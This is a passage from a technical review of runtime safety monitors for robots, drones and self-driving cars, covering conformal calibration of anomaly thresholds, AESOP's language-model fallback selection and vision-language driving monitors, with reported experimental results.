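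With fewer recorded faults, the rounding term takes up more of the 10% total. With ten faults it is 9.1%, which leaves 0.9% for *δ* and puts the threshold at the lowest recorded score. With nine it takes the full 10%, *δ* falls to zero, and the monitor raises an alarm whatever the score. This level of risk therefore requires at least about ten recorded faults. Even then, a single recorded fault with an unusually low score would set the threshold and could cause many false alarms.

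Stricter targets need many more recorded faults. A total risk of 1% requires at least 100, and the aviation standard's risk of one in a billion would require a billion. The method is therefore practical only for risks of a few per cent per run.

The bound is pessimistic in some ways because it assumes that a fault occurs in every run and that the machine breaks a limit after every missed fault. If faults occur in a third of runs and the monitor misses 10% of them, only about 3.3% of runs contain a missed fault, and some of those end safely.

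It also relies on the fallback plan's assumptions that the surviving measurements are accurate, disturbances stay within their limits, and a valid fallback exists at the start. The proof would not cover a power fault that disabled both the camera and the velocity sensor.

### Faults unlike the recorded ones

Suppose engineers calibrate the monitor on faults in rain and snow, but 30% of the faults in service come from low sun. If the low-sun faults have combinations of position and score that never occurred in the recordings, and the other faults are distributed as before, TV is 0.3 and the guaranteed probability of safety drops from 90% to 60%. If all the faults in service have such new combinations, TV is 1 and the formula gives −10%, so there is no guarantee.

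The monitor might still work well on the new faults. Glare, for example, could produce such high anomaly scores that the alarm sounds every time. TV counts any difference between the two sets of faults, including harmless ones such as higher scores or a different position on the route. But the new faults might also have low scores. Fresh road markings, for example, could score low because they resemble familiar ones, yet cause errors in the vision network. The bound has to allow for this case. Engineers cannot calculate TV until they have examples of the new faults, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

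The paper shows how to eliminate the shift between calibration and service in a fixed set of conditions. Engineers record the calibration runs with Fallback-Safe MPC itself, in the same mix of conditions as in service. During these runs, a supervisor with access to the true position, for example from a simulator or an instrumented test site, starts the fallback at the first fault. The controller then creates no shift of its own, but a change in the weather can still cause one.

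### Taxiing in bad weather

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network, trained only on 40,000 images of clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images. An error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees counted as a perception fault. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

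The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the same clear-morning images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly.

Every run began in clear weather. In about a third of them, a problem such as rain, snow, darkness or motion blur set in after 13 to 19 seconds and worsened over the next five. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on another 900.

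The share of faults that the monitor missed stayed within the bound at every risk setting. With a total risk as low as 5%, the monitor almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a fault. With a total risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Of the runs that the fallback stopped, more than 80% would otherwise have ended in failure. The rest would not have, because a perception fault does not always lead to an accident.

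Sinha and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 calibration runs contained a fault. Given how often the weather worsened, the number was probably about 33 or lower. That would be enough for a total risk of 5%, which needs at least 20 faults, but not for 2%, which needs 50.

The test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so TV was zero by design. The results support the calibration method but do not show what would happen in a kind of weather missing from the recordings. The aircraft stayed where it stopped. The guarantee covers only the first fault, so the method has no rule for returning control to the nominal plan.

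### What happens to a calibrated threshold on new tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a calibrated monitor on tasks that were not in its data. It monitors a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small separate network uses the model's internal features to estimate whether the robot is about to fail, for example by dropping an object.

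Most monitors of this kind have a bound only on false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated theirs on both successful and failed attempts, with a limit on false alarms and a target for the share of failures caught before they happened. Their procedure accepts a threshold only if the data show with 90% confidence that it meets both requirements. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials, depending on the targets.

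In every trial with an approved threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the early-detection target held in 57–90% of these trials and the false-alarm limit in 40–86%, depending on the targets. A standard conformal threshold met the false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of trials. These percentages are rough because there were few trials. Engineers can use the procedure to find out that their data are too weak for the targets, but not to predict that the next task will be different.

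### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction keeps changing the threshold as new outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for forecasts whose true outcome soon becomes known. After each forecast, the method updates the risk setting by the rule

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ),

where *δ* is the target error rate, *γ* is a step size, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès' step size of 0.005, an error lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one error, and the setting is stable only when one forecast in ten is wrong.

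This balance holds however conditions change. If the setting falls below zero, the range becomes unlimited and no further error is possible until the setting recovers. So, starting from a setting of 10%, the number of errors in any period can exceed 10% of the forecasts by at most 21. The error rate is therefore at most 10.2% over 10,000 forecasts, but it could be as high as 20.5% over 200.

The errors can also cluster. If the rule starts at 10%, it permits 23 errors in a row before the range becomes unlimited. A larger step size would shorten such runs but make the range swing between very narrow and very wide. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run rate doesn't ensure reliability at any particular moment or rule out useless solutions. For example, a forecaster could give an unlimited range nine times out of ten and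 an impossible one the tenth time.

### Predicting violations instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a safety monitor on this method. They object to anomaly scores because unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. In their example, a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. Changes to gravity or to the pole made the motion very different from what the network saw in training, but it often kept the pole upright.

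The monitor therefore predicts whether the machine will break a safety rule. One test used a small simulated racing car that had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls of a corridor. A trajectory predictor forecasts the car's next five positions, and the monitor calculates how close the car will come to a wall. Adaptive conformal prediction sets a safety margin based on how much earlier forecasts overestimated this distance. If the predicted distance is 0.5 metres and the margin is 0.25, the car could come within 0.25 metres of the wall, which is closer than the 0.3-metre limit, so the monitor raises an alarm.

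Larger forecast errors widen the margin and cause more false alarms. Lin and colleagues counter this with incremental learning, which trains additional predictors on new conditions. The monitor saves cases where its forecast was badly wrong, and an algorithm later groups them and trains a new predictor for each group. During a run, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent motion. Keeping the old predictors matters because retraining can make a predictor worse at what it had already learned. In one test, a retrained predictor became better at corners but worse on straight sections.

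The table shows results for the racing car when its controller lost five of its 21 lidar rays and when the lidar readings were very noisy. "False" is the share of alarms that were false.

| Monitor | Missing rays: missed | Missing rays: false | Noise: missed | Noise: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 52% | 0% | 21% | 3% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 44% | 15% | 10% | 21% |
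| Adaptive margin | 44% | 8% | 4% | 39% |
| Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 6% | 24% | 2% | 21% |

In the noisy case, the adaptive margin reduced misses but nearly doubled the share of false alarms compared with the fixed margin, and incremental learning removed that increase. With missing rays, the adaptive margin did not reduce misses. The fixed margin already covered 88% of forecasts, close to the 90% target, so the update rule had little to correct, yet the monitor missed 44% of the violations. Average coverage can be near the target even when the errors occur mainly at corners, where the car is most likely to hit a wall, and only better forecasts solved this problem.

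A second test used a racetrack with up to five other cars, although the predictor had trained with only one. The fixed margin covered only 64% of forecasts. Forecasts without a margin missed 18% of violations. The adaptive margin with incremental learning missed 2%, but 41% of its alarms were false.

Lin and colleagues also tried robust conformal prediction, which widens a fixed margin to allow for a shift up to a stated size. With a 10% error target, the method can handle only total variation distances below 0.1. The estimated distances in the two tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, and even familiar conditions exceeded the limit. These distances describe forecast errors rather than the faults in Fallback-Safe MPC, but they give a rough sense of scale. If the faults shifted by as much, the guaranteed probability of safety in the example with 49 recorded faults would fall from 90% to between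 76% and 45%.

For their adaptive guarantee, Lin and colleagues assume that the safety rule stays the same and that the monitor has an error-free map and the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. In the lidar tests, only the controller received faulty readings. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that their monitor is free of the perception faults that Fallback-Safe MPC is designed to detect. If no alarm occurs during a run, the theorem guarantees only that the car's average probability of satisfying the safety rule approaches at least 90% over a long run. Incremental learning also needs examples of the new conditions, so it cannot help on the first encounter with them.

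If a planner uses an adaptive margin, the margin may become so wide that no plan satisfies every limit. *CoCoNav* (2026), a navigation method for robots in crowds, checks a normal plan and a contingency plan against error bounds that it updates during operation, instead of making the margins hard constraints on the planner. The robot brakes if neither plan passes.

The update rule also needs data on what happens after each forecast. Lin and colleagues let their simulated cars drive on after an alarm, so they could see whether a violation followed. If a car brakes after an alarm, the data doesn't show what would have happened without braking, so it may be impossible to tell whether the alarm was necessary. Fallback-Safe MPC provides even less data, since each run contains at most one alarm and the drone cannot measure its true position afterwards.

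## AESOP: a fast anomaly detector and a slow language model

Fallback-Safe MPC starts its fallback after every alarm, even when the fallback is unnecessary. It also protects against a wrong position estimate but not against a fire on the landing pad. AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues published in 2024, adds a large language model to deal with both problems. After an alarm, the model assesses whether the unusual scene is dangerous and, if so, which of several fallbacks suits it. A language model can take seconds to reply, and in that time a drone can fly out of reach of a safe landing site. AESOP therefore steers the drone so that every fallback offered to the model is still possible when the reply arrives.

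### One alarm, step by step

Suppose the delivery drone is approaching its pad, with a parking lot and an open field as recovery sets. In Sinha and colleagues' simulation, the drone replans every 0.1 seconds, plans 4 seconds ahead and gives the language model up to 1.5 seconds to reply.

At each step, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and the software inserts this list into a standard text that describes the drone and its task. A small neural network converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close those directions are (1 means the same direction). The anomaly detector finds the closest match among embeddings from past normal flights. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the negative of that similarity, so a higher score means the scene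 is less like past flights. For example, an ordinary landing pad might have a closest match of 0.9 and score −0.9, while a burning one might have a closest match of 0.7 and score −0.7.

The text has to include the task because the same object can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. In Sinha and colleagues' hardware tests, other drones parked on the ground were normal, but one parked on the landing site was a hazard.

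Meanwhile, the planner computes a path to the pad and a path to each recovery set. All of these paths begin with the same command, as in Fallback-Safe MPC. The paths to the recovery sets are also identical for the first 1.5 seconds, because the language model may take that long to choose one.

When the score exceeds the threshold, the software sends the model the scene description and a list of the recovery sets within reach. The drone keeps replanning while it waits, but the time limits shrink. After half a second, the recovery paths have to coincide for only one more second, and the drone must be able to complete each of them within 3.5 seconds. The drone usually slows down, which keeps both sites within reach. If the model classifies the scene as harmless, the drone resumes its approach. If the model selects the field, the drone flies there and stays.

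The model assesses only the scene at the moment of the alarm. If people walk onto the field a second later, its reply will not account for them. Once the drone has committed to the field, the published algorithm makes no further checks and has no rule for resuming the delivery.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues assume that the drone starts with a valid plan to at least one recovery set. They prove that it then never breaks a limit on its state or commands, and that it can always reach at least one recovery set. If the model selects a recovery set after an alarm, the drone reaches it within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there, where *T* is the planning horizon in steps. In the simulation, *T* + 1 steps take 4.1 seconds.

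The proof extends the argument behind Fallback-Safe MPC, that the unused part of a valid plan is still valid one step later. During the wait, the drone follows only the stretch that the recovery paths share, so it can still complete any of them.

The theorem assumes that the drone moves exactly as its equations predict, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC allows for limited disturbances and estimation errors. The equations for the physical drone left out the extra lift that a drone gets near the ground. That lift pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the alternative site, although it did land.

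The theorem also covers only the drone's motion. If the detector misses the fire, the drone can land on the burning pad without breaking any limit. If the model wrongly classifies the fire as harmless or selects a crowded field, the drone carries out that decision as reliably as it would a good one. The route can be unsafe even when the landing site is well chosen. Ganai and colleagues point out that AESOP does not avoid hazards such as fires or people on the way to a recovery set unless they are already among the planner's limits.

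Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared after one to four seconds. They counted a flight as successful if the drone safely reached the recovery set the model had selected.

| Planner | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, waiting for the model's reply | 23% |
| No recovery plan until the reply | 15% |

In one failed flight, a drone using Fallback-Safe MPC had paths to two grassy fields when the anomaly detector raised an alarm. The drone kept flying towards its goal while the language model was working, and by the time the model replied with a choice of field, the fallback paths led to a rooftop and a parking lot. The drone could no longer reach the field, so it crash-landed.

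The 23% is not a fair measure of Fallback-Safe MPC as originally designed, because it starts its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds. The comparison shows how much a delay hurts performance when the planner doesn't allow for it. AESOP's 100% follows from its design and does not measure whether the model selected the right site.

### A threshold set from normal flights

Sinha and colleagues' standard threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from normal flights. They compare each recorded scene only with the others, since it would match itself perfectly. If new scenes resemble the recorded ones, about 5% should trigger a false alarm. At ten scenes a second, a five-minute flight has 3,000 scenes, of which about 150 would exceed the threshold, probably in clusters. The language model's second check is therefore important even when nothing is wrong.

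Unlike the threshold in Fallback-Safe MPC, this one puts no limit on misses, because it doesn't use any examples of danger. Sinha and colleagues' tests in the CARLA driving simulator show the effect. The anomalies were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. Three embedding models had the same false-alarm rate but very different miss rates:

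| Embedding model | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (text, 110 million parameters) | 31% | 5% |
| Mistral (text, 7 billion parameters) | 5% | 5% |
| CLIP (images) | 14% | 5% |

Mistral took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, too long for a drone that replans ten times a second. MPNet took 0.028 seconds, so the physical drone used it.

The false-alarm rate also rises when conditions differ from those in the stored data. When Sinha and colleagues removed normal scenes on the test routes from that data, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because its embeddings also reflect the appearance of a street. Mistral's rose to 19%. The two text models also benefited in these tests from lists of objects that the researchers had corrected. With the object detector's raw output, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to about 70%. The object detector often described ordinary simulated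 stop signs as pictures of stop signs, which made them hard to distinguish from the billboard.

A small model can be enough for simpler scenes described in text. In a set of 18,400 invented air-taxi scenarios, MPNet correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or anomalous, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. MPNet did better because it had access to records of what was normal for that aircraft. But it needs broad records, because otherwise a swarming flock of birds may look similar enough to a single bird to pass as normal.

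For the hardware tests, the researchers recorded more data with unfamiliar objects in the scene. They set the threshold to detect at least 90% of the anomalies instead of using the 95th percentile. This took missed anomalies into account but lacked the statistical guarantee of conformal prediction.

Some faults hardly change the scene description, so no threshold on its embedding will detect them reliably. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested AESOP's detector on 240 runs of a robotic crane, some with a weakened motor or a collision. They measured average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds. With accurate motion tracking, the detector scored 0.47, compared with 0.17 for random guessing and 0.77 for a physics simulation that predicted the crane's movement. With cameras alone, it scored only 0.24.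 AESOP's designers intended it for unusual scenes, so a drone would need a separate monitor for its motors.

A threshold set from normal runs can also make a weak score look good. Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines a vision-language model that assesses the robot's progress with a fast check of whether the robot's successive plans agree. The fast check adds up its scores during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. *EgoOddball* (2026) replaced this score with elapsed time, raising the alarm when a run lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. This timer averaged 89–100% accuracy across failed and successful runs, depending on the task, and none of Sentinel's monitors was clearly better.

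A timer can detect that a robot is stuck, but its alarm would come too late to stop a drone from landing on a fire. Two detectors with similar accuracy can differ in whether they raise the alarm in time, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting the last moment at which an intervention could still prevent harm.

### The latency budget

AESOP's guarantee holds only if the model replies within *K* steps. The 1.5 seconds in the simulation was consistent with an earlier report on GPT-4. When Sinha and colleagues queried the models over the internet from the drone's computer and had them reason step by step, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9.

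GPT-4, the slower model, was better at assessing anomalies than GPT-3.5. In the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and, wrongly, in 10% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 with reasoning were 82% and 28%. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning first, it detected only 65% of the dangers. The physical drone planned 10 seconds ahead, so GPT-4's average reply would have arrived after the plan had run out. The drone used GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's better scores do not apply to it.

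To choose *K* for the drone, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and took the 95th percentile of the reply times, 4.3 seconds. About one reply in 20 should therefore arrive late, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. No replies were late in their flights, but they left the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work. A larger *K* would make late replies rarer, but the drone would have to keep its options available for longer, which generally means flying more slowly.

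A few very slow replies can make *K* hard to choose. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports 30 timed runs of a vision-language model that controls a robot. The median was 6.1 seconds and half the runs took between 5.0 and 6.7, but the longest took 48.8. About a tenth of the runs needed another attempt because the first output had the wrong format. A *K* of twice the median would still have been too short for the slowest replies. AESOP reduces this risk by requiring a short, fixed output format.

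The flights demonstrated the system in a few situations. The drone's task was to land on a red box, but it could instead land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. It landed normally when only familiar objects lay on the ground. An unfamiliar keyboard triggered an alarm, but the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone continued. When another drone occupied the red box, the model chose the blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it chose the holding zone.

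A fallback requires both an alarm and the model's agreement, so the model's misses add to the detector's. If the detector caught 95% of hazards and the model recognised 89% of those, only about 85% of hazards would lead to a fallback.

### What later designs changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now obsolete, but later models also gave better answers when they had more time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted AESOP's two stages for a small autonomous boat and tested vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes containing fires, warning signs, divers' flags or people in the water. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining it and proposing a safe action. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 in 59 seconds.

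The boat's anomaly detector uses a vision-language model to summarise each image in a sentence, so it processes at most about one image a second. Using AESOP's 95th-percentile rule and 1,000 normal images, it flagged all ten artificial anomalies and about 4% of 100 new normal images. Because only ten anomalies were tested, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

After an alarm, a vision-language model chooses one of up to 15 short, straight paths over open water or tells the boat to hold position. Christensen and colleagues also added the timeout rule that AESOP lacked. If the reply is late or invalid, the boat holds position and notifies a remote operator, who can take control at any time. Holding position is a reasonable default for a boat in a harbour, though not beside a fire. A drone could hover instead, but only until its battery ran out.

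Choosing a path was harder for the model than describing the danger. The best method, a majority vote of three GPT-5 replies, chose a path that human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes, while always holding position was acceptable in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap. In five trials on the water, the researchers triggered the alarm by hand, so these trials tested the response but not the detector. The model took about 30 seconds to reply.

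Ganai and colleagues reduced the delay by doing most of the slow work before the alarm. During normal flight, their drone uses one model to find possible landing points, which takes 5.8 seconds, and another to list kinds of danger, which takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds depending on the model. It stores both results. After an alarm, it takes 0.011 seconds to check a description of the surroundings against the list and about 1.3 seconds to plan a path. On the walking robot's data, the stored list averaged 90% accuracy over safe and unsafe descriptions, compared with 87% for the best reasoning model queried directly.

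This speed has drawbacks. A stored landing point may be occupied by the time the drone needs it, and the list must include something close to the actual danger. The drone also starts searching for a path only after the alarm. If the search fails, the drone tries another landing point, but unlike AESOP, which guarantees that at least one recovery set is within reach, it has no such guarantee for its landing points.

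*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes a robot for city streets that does not wait for the model. A fast planner keeps steering during the model's delays of one to two seconds, and the software combines the planner's ratings of possible paths with the model's latest preference. In real-world tests, people had to intervene much less often than with the planner alone. But the model can only choose among the planner's suggestions, so it cannot help when all of them are bad. The method also does not ensure that the robot can still reach a recovery set.

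Sinha and colleagues also suggested that the detector could learn from the language model, so that a harmless anomaly would not trigger the slow check twice. This would reduce false alarms, but if the model wrongly dismissed a hazard, the detector might ignore it from then on. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a robot that stores dangers instead of harmless anomalies. If the robot survives a disturbance, a vision-language model infers the cause, and the robot adds the cause's embedding to a library. A fast detector then looks for similar objects, so the robot can recognise the danger early the next time.

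## Vision-language models as driving monitors

AESOP queries its slow model only after a fast detector raises an alarm. Several designs for cars instead run a vision-language model (VLM) regularly to check the road scene, the planned path or the car's actual motion.

### What these models add to distance rules

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of road scenes in which familiar objects appear in a misleading context. The examples include a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights, both of which also appear in AESOP's tests, and a full moon that resembles a traffic light. A distance rule such as RSS works from positions and speeds, so a car that stops for the billboard can keep a safe distance from everything around it and break no RSS rule.

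When the hazard is a solid object in the lane, a distance rule may be enough. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety layers in a simulated encounter with a pedestrian. The cars that used RSS, model predictive control or a VLM-based system all avoided the pedestrian. A car that monitored its planner's uncertainty hit the pedestrian because its warning did not last the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention.

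VLMs differ greatly in how well they recognise misleading scenes. Brusnicki and colleagues asked 33 models whether each of 100 road images showed an anomalous scene, and half did. Recall, the share of anomalies that a model flagged, ranged from 16% to 82%, and average response times ranged from 2.6 to 28.7 seconds. Asking one model to describe the road, infrastructure, moving objects and surroundings separately before classifying the scene raised its recall from 62% to 90%, but this took five queries and almost 18 seconds.

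Brusnicki and colleagues then used this slow procedure to label thousands of images, had people correct about half of the labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrected examples. On 1,020 new images from the same collection, the trained model had a recall of 90.8% and an accuracy of 93.8%, and took 0.08 seconds per image. Half of the test images were anomalous, so the model must have flagged about 3% of the normal ones.

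After a model recognises an odd scene, the system must still work out what the car should do. *Vision and Language* (2026) identifies turning a description of the scene into a reliably safe action as the main unsolved problem.

### The semantic observer

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, March 2026) proposes letting a VLM take control from the main driving software. The VLM runs once or twice a second, outside the main control loop. It examines five video frames taken a second apart and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly". If it answers "Anomaly" with high confidence, control passes to a fail-safe stack. In Simplex terms, the VLM acts as a learned decision module, but the paper does not specify when the main software would regain control.

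The VLM, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, has 7 billion parameters and took about 25 seconds per frame without optimisation. Faster software and more compact number formats cut this to about half a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres. The total delay can be longer, because a new hazard must first appear in one of the sampled frames. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that VLM supervisors run only about one check per second, which limits their use against fast-developing collisions.

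One way to speed up a model is quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Runwal and colleagues compared three formats on clips from practice material for the UK driving theory test:

| Format | Hazards flagged (of 66) | Normal cases flagged (of 180) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 51 (77.3%) | 84 (47%) | 0.485 s |
| INT8 (8-bit) | 50 (75.8%) | 81 (45%) | 0.787 s |
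| NF4 (4-bit) | 7 (10.6%) | 18 (10%) | 0.436 s |

The 4-bit version missed almost nine in ten hazards, but two common ways of testing, using still images and measuring overall accuracy, would not have revealed this. On still images of road damage, its recall was 47.0%, slightly better than the 8-bit version's 45.1%. On the video clips, it had the highest overall accuracy, 68.7%, because most cases were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. Runwal and colleagues conclude that developers must not use the 4-bit format for video.

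Their hazard analysis sets targets of at least 90% recall and at least 80% precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. They count the precision target as met, with 82.8%, but that figure comes from the still images, 79% of which showed damage. The model also flagged 38% of the undamaged roads in those images. On video, which the observer would use on the road, it met neither target, and the 16-bit version's precision was 37.8%.

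Runwal and colleagues present this as a feasibility study and state that the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves. They used recorded images and clips, so they did not test whether a handover would come in time or leave the car safer.

### Separate thresholds for safe and unsafe plans

Runwal and colleagues used the model's default decision threshold. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) instead sets the threshold by conformal prediction, as Sinha and colleagues did for the drone. Its monitor receives the front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe. A plan counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning causes a collision.

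The monitor outputs a set of labels. The set includes "safe" if the estimated probability of safety is high enough, and "unsafe" if the estimated probability of danger is high enough, so it can contain one label, both or neither. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the set includes "unsafe".

A single threshold for both labels can meet an average target and still miss every unsafe plan. Suppose engineers have 1,000 recorded plans, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and require the answer to include the correct label in 90% of cases. That allows 100 errors, and if the model handles safe plans well and unsafe ones badly, all 100 could be on unsafe plans. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes the same tendency in unbalanced data, where a shared threshold leads to answers that include the correct label more often than the target requires for the common class and less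 often for the rare class.

Label-conditional calibration sets a threshold for each label from the examples with that label. Only the 100 unsafe plans, not the 900 safe ones, then determine when the monitor may drop "unsafe". If new unsafe plans resemble the recorded ones, the monitor drops "unsafe" for at most 10% of them on average.

This limits the share of dangerous plans that pass as safe, but it does not limit the share of "safe" answers that are wrong. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) states this guarantee explicitly for identity photographs, where at most a chosen share of the photographs that break a rule receive "compliant" as their only label.

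Marques and colleagues add a local adjustment, because some scenes may be harder for a VLM than others. For each new plan, the monitor gives more weight to recorded plans from similar scenes. They then compute a correction for each label from a separate set of recordings. The monitor also uses a simple classifier, trained on the VLM's internal features, in place of the probabilities behind the VLM's written answer. With those probabilities, the same method flagged over 95% of safe plans.

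The researchers collected 40,455 frames in the CARLA simulator, from scenarios with hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls across it. They tested the monitor on 15,321 frames from scenarios they had not used for calibration, with a 90% target and two VLMs of about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the share of unsafe and safe plans that each version flagged.

| Version | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: safe | Cosmos: unsafe | Cosmos: safe |
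|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Local adjustment, shared correction | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, no local adjustment | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Separate thresholds and local adjustment | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The raw models missed most collisions. The full method caught almost nine in ten, but it also flagged about half of all safe plans.

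In theory, the version with separate thresholds and no local adjustment should also have flagged at least 90% of unsafe plans, but it flagged only 77.5% and 80.5%. This shows that the theorem's assumption failed in this test. The test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios, and neighbouring video frames are not independent examples. The full method's results near 90% are therefore experimental findings that the theorem does not guarantee for a new scenario, and Marques and colleagues say they are sensitive to the method's settings.

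With Qwen, the full method returned both labels on 37.6% of frames and "unsafe" alone on about 20%. Marques and colleagues suggest that the car could respond differently in these two cases. It might slow down gently, leave a larger gap or request another plan when both labels are returned, and brake only when "unsafe" is returned alone.

Braking only when a plan lacks the "safe" label would limit needless braking. The threshold for that label also has a 10% target, so at most 10% of safe plans should lose it, if they resemble the recorded ones. But the 90% detection target would no longer apply to the brake, because a dangerous plan that received both labels would trigger only the milder response, which might not prevent a collision.

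### Comparing the required action with the car's motion

Whether an unusual scene leads to a failure depends on how the car responds. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign but stop for a fire hose full of water across the lane. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, November 2026) presents a monitor that assesses the scene and the car's action together.

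A VLM receives 2.5 seconds of video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The excerpt ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does, so it doesn't show the outcome. The software then classifies the car's recorded motion and compares it with the prediction using a hand-written rule. If the VLM predicted that the car should wait, the car must have waited. If it predicted a stop, the car must have stopped or waited. If it predicted that the car should continue or slow, the car may have done either. Any other combination counts as an anomaly.

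Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed a wrong response. It classified 195 clips correctly (83.0%), compared with 175 (74.5%) for the same model judging the video in one step. The monitor missed fewer anomalies (25 compared with 51) but raised more false alarms on the 125 normal clips (15 compared with 9).

Almost all the remaining difficulty is in predicting the right action, since the comparison was correct in 180 of the 181 clips where the prediction was acceptable. But the rule treats "continue" and "slow" as interchangeable, so a car that brakes sharply for a billboard without stopping passes the check.

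In a variant with a hand-picked end point for each excerpt, the monitor detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to a harmless object, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a hose it was about to drive over. A safety brake would help in the second kind of case.

The accuracy figure may also be too high for new scenes. Adejumo and colleagues chose part of the prompt by comparing more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips. When they trained the model on some clips, its accuracy reached 93.6% on other clips from the same scenarios but was about 73% on unfamiliar groups of scenes. The median processing time was 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. Adejumo and colleagues assessed motion that had already happened and did not test intervention, so for now the method suits reviewing recorded drives.

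### Checking stated reasoning against the trajectory

Some driving models produce a written explanation along with each planned path. An explanation from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, might be that the car will change lanes because the vehicle ahead is slow. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines whether a monitor could use this text as a specification and raise an alarm when the path does not match it.

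The explanations must first be correct. Researchers annotated 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand and judged 50 of the explanations unreliable. Most of these described the scene wrongly, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Explanations for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but explanations for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

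Among the 100 pairs with reliable explanations, 26 paths did not match the text. Seven of these 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

A language model judged how well the text matched the path, on a scale from 1 to 5. It made many errors when it had only the path's coordinates. In one case, the text described a nudge to the left around a bin, while the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car had in fact moved left relative to the lane. Giving the judge the path's position relative to the lane centre removed many such false alarms.

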